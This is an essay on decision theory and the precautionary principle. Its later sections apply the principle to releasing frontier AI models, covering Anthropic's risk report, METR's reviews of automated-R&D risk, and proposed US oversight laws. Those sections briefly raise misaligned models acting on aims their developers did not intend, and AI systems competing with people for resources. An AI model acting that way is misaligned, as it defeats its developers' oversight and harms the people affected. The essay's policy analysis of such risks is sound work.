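People who answer no can use a coherent decision rule, the lexical-utility model, which Paul Bartha and several co-authors have developed. It scores each outcome on two scales. The catastrophe scale gives −1 to a catastrophic outcome and 0 to any other, and an ordinary utility scale covers everything else. A decision-maker picks the act with the highest expected score on the catastrophe scale, which means the lowest probability of catastrophe, and uses the ordinary scale only to break ties.

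In the earlier example, both acts score −0.3 on the catastrophe scale. If the ordinary scale counts deaths, the act after the swap ranks higher, as covariance requires. The trade-off theorems don't apply to the model either, because it violates the Archimedean condition. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, grants that the model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity requires that a good enough chance of something better can justify some risk of even the worst outcome.

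Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, have since extended the model to cover dividing resources among several possible catastrophes. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalised it again to include ethical catastrophes. They had in mind policies such as barring men who have sex with men from giving blood, a precaution against infection that may amount to discrimination.

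Its weakness is the line between catastrophe and all other outcomes. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic, where a certain number of intensive-care patients counts as catastrophic. If the worst forecast is one patient below that number, a large enough economic gain can justify staying open. But if an unreliable expert then forecasts one more patient, and the government gives him any credence, no economic gain can justify it.

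Making the line vague does not solve the problem. If one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, the government can move through a series of policies, each with one more patient and a larger economic gain, and prefer each to the last. It will eventually reach a clear catastrophe, which it considers worse than the policy it started with, so its preferences form a cycle. If it instead forbids both options whenever the line is unclear, it may have no permissible option left.

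Extinction may be a natural place for a sharp line, but then tiny probabilities become decisive. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Under the lexical rule, anyone who thought they had the slightest chance of being right would have had to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits. Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off only moves the problem to the cut-off. Bartha and his co-authors defend the model partly as a practical approximation for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, and Stefánsson accepts that it may sometimes do better there than trying to calculate expected utility.

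### A defence or a concession?

None of these theorems applies directly to Steele's guidelines, which leave the choice to a standard decision rule. Stefánsson lists her paper among the readings his argument does not affect, and Stewart takes no position on readings that do not treat precaution as a formal rule. An agency that follows her guidelines and then maximises expected utility with finite values satisfies covariance and accepts trade-offs.

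Steele's reading keeps this protection only if the agency builds no precautionary rule into the set-up, which means keeping risky acts on its list and giving their outcomes finite values. Suppose the agency instead removes any act whose chance of catastrophe is at least five percentage points above that of the safest act. It has then adopted Peterson's second version under another name, and comparing the six policies two at a time would give it the same circular ranking. Giving catastrophes a value of minus infinity would likewise rule out trade-offs.

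In one respect Steele concedes exactly what Peterson wanted. In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, Peterson (2007) objects only to using the principle to choose between acts. He thinks it can legitimately guide beliefs. His example is the 2006 trial of the drug TGN1412 in London, in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving it at almost the same time. Researchers who had assumed that a new drug was dangerous until shown to be safe might have treated the volunteers one by one, and they would not have needed a special decision rule to do so.

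Steele's claim that the principle's value lies outside formal decision theory was a positive proposal. It was probably not a retreat from Peterson's proof, since her paper appeared in the same year as his theorem. Steele and Peterson also differ over the burden of proof. Peterson accepts that risk assessors should worry more about missing a real hazard than about raising a false alarm. But he rejects reversing the burden of proof, because he thinks people who already believe genetically modified food is safe should not have to change their minds without a reason.

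This is hard to reconcile with Peterson's advice to presume that a new drug is dangerous. It is also a weak objection to a burden of proof in regulation, since an agency can require evidence from a company before approving a crop without telling anyone what to believe about the crop. Steele can therefore agree with Peterson about decision rules and still want more from precaution than he does.

### Whether caution also belongs in the rule

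Steele's own work suggests that good preparation may not be enough. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) examines the Ellsberg paradox, a puzzle about bets with unknown odds. In its usual form, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for drawing black, but would rather win it for drawing "black or yellow" than for drawing "red or yellow". An expected-utility maximiser would have the first preference only if she thought there were fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if she thought there were more than 30.

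Steele found good reasons to represent such a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities. Here the probability of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds. Either bet in each pair is then permissible, because each is best under some probability in the set. This makes the usual choices rational but does not explain why people firmly prefer them.

The philosopher Isaac Levi added a tie-breaker based on security, which lets a person choose the permissible option whose lowest expected value is highest. It favors red over black, because red guarantees an expected $33.33 while black could be worth nothing. It also favors "black or yellow", which guarantees an expected $66.67, over "red or yellow", which guarantees only $33.33. Steele called a rule of this kind "very plausible", but argued that it breaks with expected utility theory more seriously than Levi thought. One such break is that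 the preference reverses between the two pairs of bets, although the only difference is that yellow now wins on both sides.

Stewart offers the same two-stage rule as an alternative way to express precaution. The decision-maker first keeps only the acts that are best under at least one admissible probability, and then applies the security test to those. With a single precise probability, the rule reduces to maximising expected utility, so it adds caution only when the evidence does not determine precise probabilities.

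In the pesticide case, the probability of harm is between 1 and 10 per cent and there is no substitute, so expected utility alone does not determine whether to approve or ban the pesticide. Under the security test, a ban is better, because approval could be worth as little as −21, against 0 for a ban. If further research narrows the range to between 1 and 3 per cent, approval is worth at least 0.7 and the agency should approve the pesticide. Under the lexical-utility model, an agency that counted the loss of pollinators as a catastrophe would ban the pesticide with either range.

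Stewart acknowledges that some people will object to any strict order of stages, since a large gain in security might justify a small sacrifice elsewhere, or the reverse. His rule still fills a gap in Steele's 2006 proposal. Under her guidelines, the agency would honestly report the range of 1 to 10 per cent, and Levi's tie-breaker gives it a way to act on that range. But adopting the tie-breaker would change the standard decision rule, which her reading of the precautionary principle was supposed to leave alone.

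## From unknown possibilities to advanced AI, 2021 to 2026

In her 2006 guidelines, Steele asks decision-makers to represent all the potential outcomes of an act, but they can't include outcomes that nobody has thought of. Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson call this problem limited awareness in their 2021 book, *Beyond Uncertainty*. In their sense, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision without more research or reflection. Early industrialists had limited awareness because they had no idea that their factories could warm the planet. Someone who forgets to think about her health when she chooses a career also has limited awareness.

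One of their examples is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that might eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not that it may eat native plants instead, and she overlooks the option of using a targeted chemical. When Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, it wiped out the cactus, but some other introductions of this kind went badly.

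### Leaving room in the table

Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can expect to become more aware without knowing what they will become aware of. Someone who has been surprised in new or very complex situations has reason to expect surprises in similar ones. Radical technological change is a prime example of such a situation.

Steele and Stefánsson's main case is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker may have thought of an outcome, such as severe smog, without knowing all the forms it could take. She may later discover more of those forms, which Steele and Stefánsson call *refinement*, or discover a possibility that falls under none of the outcomes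 she had considered, which they call *expansion*.

To allow for expansion, she adds a column headed "??" to her decision table. This is a "subjective catch-all", which stands only for the broad kind of surprise that she herself suspects, and not for everything she has missed. She can give it a probability and a value like any other entry. With some invented numbers, the table might look like this:

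| | Outcomes she has thought of (90%) | ?? (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the particles | 10 | −150 | −6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the particles is better in every case she can describe, but she should still do nothing because she expects the surprises to be bad. Her caution is consistent with maximising expected utility. An agency that follows Steele's guidelines can therefore account for unknown dangers without changing the standard decision rule.

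The result depends entirely on the 10 per cent and the −150. Steele and Stefánsson think the policymaker can base such figures on what she already knows, for instance that the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were harmful disruptions. But the record is mixed, since their examples of unforeseen results also include the pocket-sized computer with access to most of human knowledge, which few people would call a disaster. Doing nothing can also have unforeseen results. If the catch-all is worth −70 when she does nothing, the value of doing nothing falls to −7, and releasing the particles is again the better choice.

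They do propose one constraint on the figures, called Awareness Reflection. If a person expects only to become more aware, not confused or biased, her present probabilities should equal the average of those she expects to have later. An official who predicts that her estimate of a danger will rise once she understands a technology better should therefore raise it now. This is a good argument against waiting for proof. But the constraint does not restrict the predictions, so an official who expects no bad news can leave her estimate unchanged.

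Planners also have practical ways to shrink the catch-all. In scenario planning, they pick the few factors that matter most and work through extreme combinations of them. For future greenhouse gas emissions, two such factors are population and the direction of technological change. Software can also sort even millions of scenarios into groups people can understand. Steele and Stefánsson see these methods as attempts to cover the whole range of possibilities roughly, so that later discoveries fill in details without changing which option is best, though they accept that these attempts can fail.

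Their chapter on solar radiation management doesn't mention the precautionary principle in its argument, but a footnote cites two papers by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, one of them about the principle.

### Precaution against unpleasant surprises

In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue that someone who has discovered possibilities she had missed, and has never found her list to be complete, has inductive grounds for thinking that her present list is also incomplete. This doesn't give her a probability for the possibilities she has missed. But if most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation that covers only known risks will be too favourable to poorly understood projects, and Grant and Quiggin see precaution as a way to offset that bias.

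They formulate the principle in two ways, both of which require a secure option, such as rejecting a project, that exposes the decision-maker to no surprises. The strong form excludes any course of action open to unfavourable surprises. This is too strict, because it forbids even studying a project's hazards. Suppose a project appears to be worth 10, and a study of its hazards costs 1. If the study reveals a serious hazard and she rejects the project, she ends up with −1, worse than the 0 she would have had by rejecting it at the start.

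The modified form permits a risky course if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. Studying the project before deciding yields 9 if nothing bad turns up and −1 if something does, so it is better than immediate rejection if the chance of a bad surprise is below 90 per cent. Grant and Quiggin prove more generally that the modified form does better than the strong form whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not, assuming only that the loss under the fallback is smaller than the project's gain.

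Grant and Quiggin describe precaution as a constraint that people must satisfy before they apply standard decision theory, which sounds much like Steele's view. But their strong form rules out options however large the known benefits are. That makes it closer to a decision rule than her guidelines are, and theorems such as Stewart's, which do not affect her guidelines, may affect it. The strong form also depends on the secure option. Grant and Quiggin concede that without one the principle might rule out every decision, as its critics say.

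### One AI system or the whole series

Steele does not appear to have applied the precautionary principle to advanced AI, although an ANU project called Humanising Machine Intelligence supported her research for the 2021 book. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses the principle's application to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, which cites Steele's 2006 paper. Vredenburgh is replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who examine how humanity might survive powerful AI. One way is to ban it, and Vredenburgh asks whether the precautionary principle would lead politicians to do that.

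Very roughly, Steele takes the principle to forbid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. The principle does not specify whether to assess one choice or a set of choices, so officials must decide that before they can apply it. Deploying one slightly more advanced system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, for example in medicine, so the principle would probably favour going ahead. All such choices together may create a substantial risk of human extinction, so the principle would probably favour caution about the set. Because the two assessments lead to opposite conclusions, officials can't look for a policy that passes both.

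Vredenburgh credits the underlying point to Johanna Thoma's paper "Time for Caution", which calls these cumulative risk cases. Even knowing that the threshold is close does little to help an official, because the threshold is probably vague and one more system never seems to make the difference.

If 100 releases each carry an independent 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5 per cent. A regulator who judges each release separately and forbids any with a risk above 1 per cent would approve all 100, although the combined risk passes 1 per cent at the eleventh.

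The risks may also interact. Vredenburgh uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a nuclear war, which a few people with central control could start. Accumulative risks build up as connected systems grow weaker, until some trigger makes the systems collapse. Vredenburgh compares them to the financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. If AI gradually weakens political, economic and military systems in this way, there may be no early accident to alert anyone. She suggests testing how well whole systems would withstand a shock, as central banks have done since the crisis.

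She is not optimistic, because she expects politicians' time horizons to determine which set of choices they assess, and their record on climate change suggests that those horizons will be short. The remaining hope is that an accident will bring about a ban, but a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules loose so that an accident would rally support for a ban would be using the accident's victims as a mere means.

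Her argument is strong against a principle with a threshold. Steele's version has no threshold, because it leaves the choice to a standard rule such as expected utility. Under that rule, it matters much less whether the agency assesses a single release or all of them together. Suppose each release brings a benefit of 1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −2,000. One release is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and 100 releases are worth about 100 − 190 = −90, so the agency rejects them either way. If a catastrophe is worth −500, it accepts them either way, at 0.5 for one release and about 52 for all 100. The two assessments lead to different decisions only near the break-even point. This holds only if the agency does not round 0.1 per cent down to zero, which a cut-off for remote possibilities could cause it to do.

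This works because the risks in the example are independent and the benefits simply add up. Accumulative risks are different. Imagine that the banking system could cope with AI traders at 50 banks but not at 51. An official who considers the first bank's application on its own will find no danger. To assess it properly, she has to estimate how many other banks will follow, and whether her approval makes them more likely to. Steele's guidelines require this, since a failure caused partly by later deployments is still a potential outcome of the first approval.

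Steele's guidelines don't settle which acts a decision-maker should compare. A company can choose only among its own releases, but a legislature can adopt a policy that covers everyone's, and the instruction to compare feasible alternatives gives it a reason to consider one. The guidelines don't specify how many years or which kinds of system the policy should cover, so two legislatures could draw those boundaries differently, reach opposite decisions, and both follow the guidelines correctly.

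### Releasing, delaying or restricting a model

A company with a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, might see its decision as a choice between releasing the model and delaying it. Steele's first guideline would have it look for alternatives, such as releasing the model only to vetted users or halting its own use of the model. The second option is easy to overlook. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its own models, the AI company Anthropic discusses misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that some kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through use inside the company. If that is right, delaying the release while staff keep using the model leaves most of this danger in place.

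Delay is also not a secure option of the kind that Grant and Quiggin require. It postpones the benefits, and a competitor may release a similar model in the meantime, in which case one company's delay removes only part of the risk. A delay that bound every developer would come closer, but no single company can impose one. A restricted release resembles the fallback in the modified form of the principle if the company can withdraw the model. It can do so if it runs the model only on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

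The list of outcomes needs a catch-all for those nobody has thought of, and Anthropic in effect estimates how likely one is. It argues that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and that its analysis of the possible threats is sufficient. It bases the first claim partly on experience with its earlier models. Under Grant and Quiggin's reasoning, experience supports the opposite conclusion, because people who thought they had listed every danger have so often been wrong. Which experience is the better guide depends on how closely new models resemble old ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

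The ideals of sustainable development give some guidance on values. Human extinction would be the most complete failure to leave anything to future generations, so anyone who holds these ideals would weigh it very heavily. But the ideals also include meeting the needs of people alive now, some of whom would go without better medicine during a delay, and they don't determine how to weigh the two against each other. Vredenburgh adds that AI systems might compete with people for resources until the average human life was so poor that the result was as bad as extinction. Ideals about sharing resources fairly between generations apply quite directly to that case, though they don't determine how poor a life would have to be for the result to be that bad. Steele's later book doesn't address these questions, since she and Stefánsson take a decision-maker's values as given.

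### Who must show that a model is safe

Grant and Quiggin also model how the burden of proof affects a developer's willingness to study its product. In their model, the developer receives the benefit of a project and society bears the damage, so the developer pays for a study only if the regulator would otherwise reject the project and the project is profitable enough. The model leaves out reputation, other legal duties and a developer's own fear of disaster, any of which might lead an AI company to study its systems anyway.

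METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR objected to the evidence for this conclusion, so the risk may still have been very low.

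A regulator who accepted METR's finding would let the models through if the public has to prove danger, but would have a reason to hold them back if the company has to show that the risk is very low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is much less useful as a precaution if the company alone decides when its models have crossed it.

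METR has no legal power to stop a release. For the October review, its staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Still, a burden of proof means little when the party that bears it controls what the reviewer can see and publish.

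Some members of the US Congress want to write the burden of proof into law. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called in September for a law that would place independent monitors in all AI companies. The senator's MONITOR Act goes further and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This puts the burden on the developer, as the Wingspread participants wanted, though how heavy it would be depends on the standard for approval.

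Approving models one at a time is open to Vredenburgh's objection, since a regulator could approve 100 models that each carry a 0.1 per cent risk. The regulator could keep a running total of the risk instead, but then the first companies to apply would use up the allowance. Approval before release may also come too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally.

A rival proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, deals with both problems. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, could also require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would regulate the series of models as well as each model in it. Hashim and colleagues think the Act's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the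 government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.
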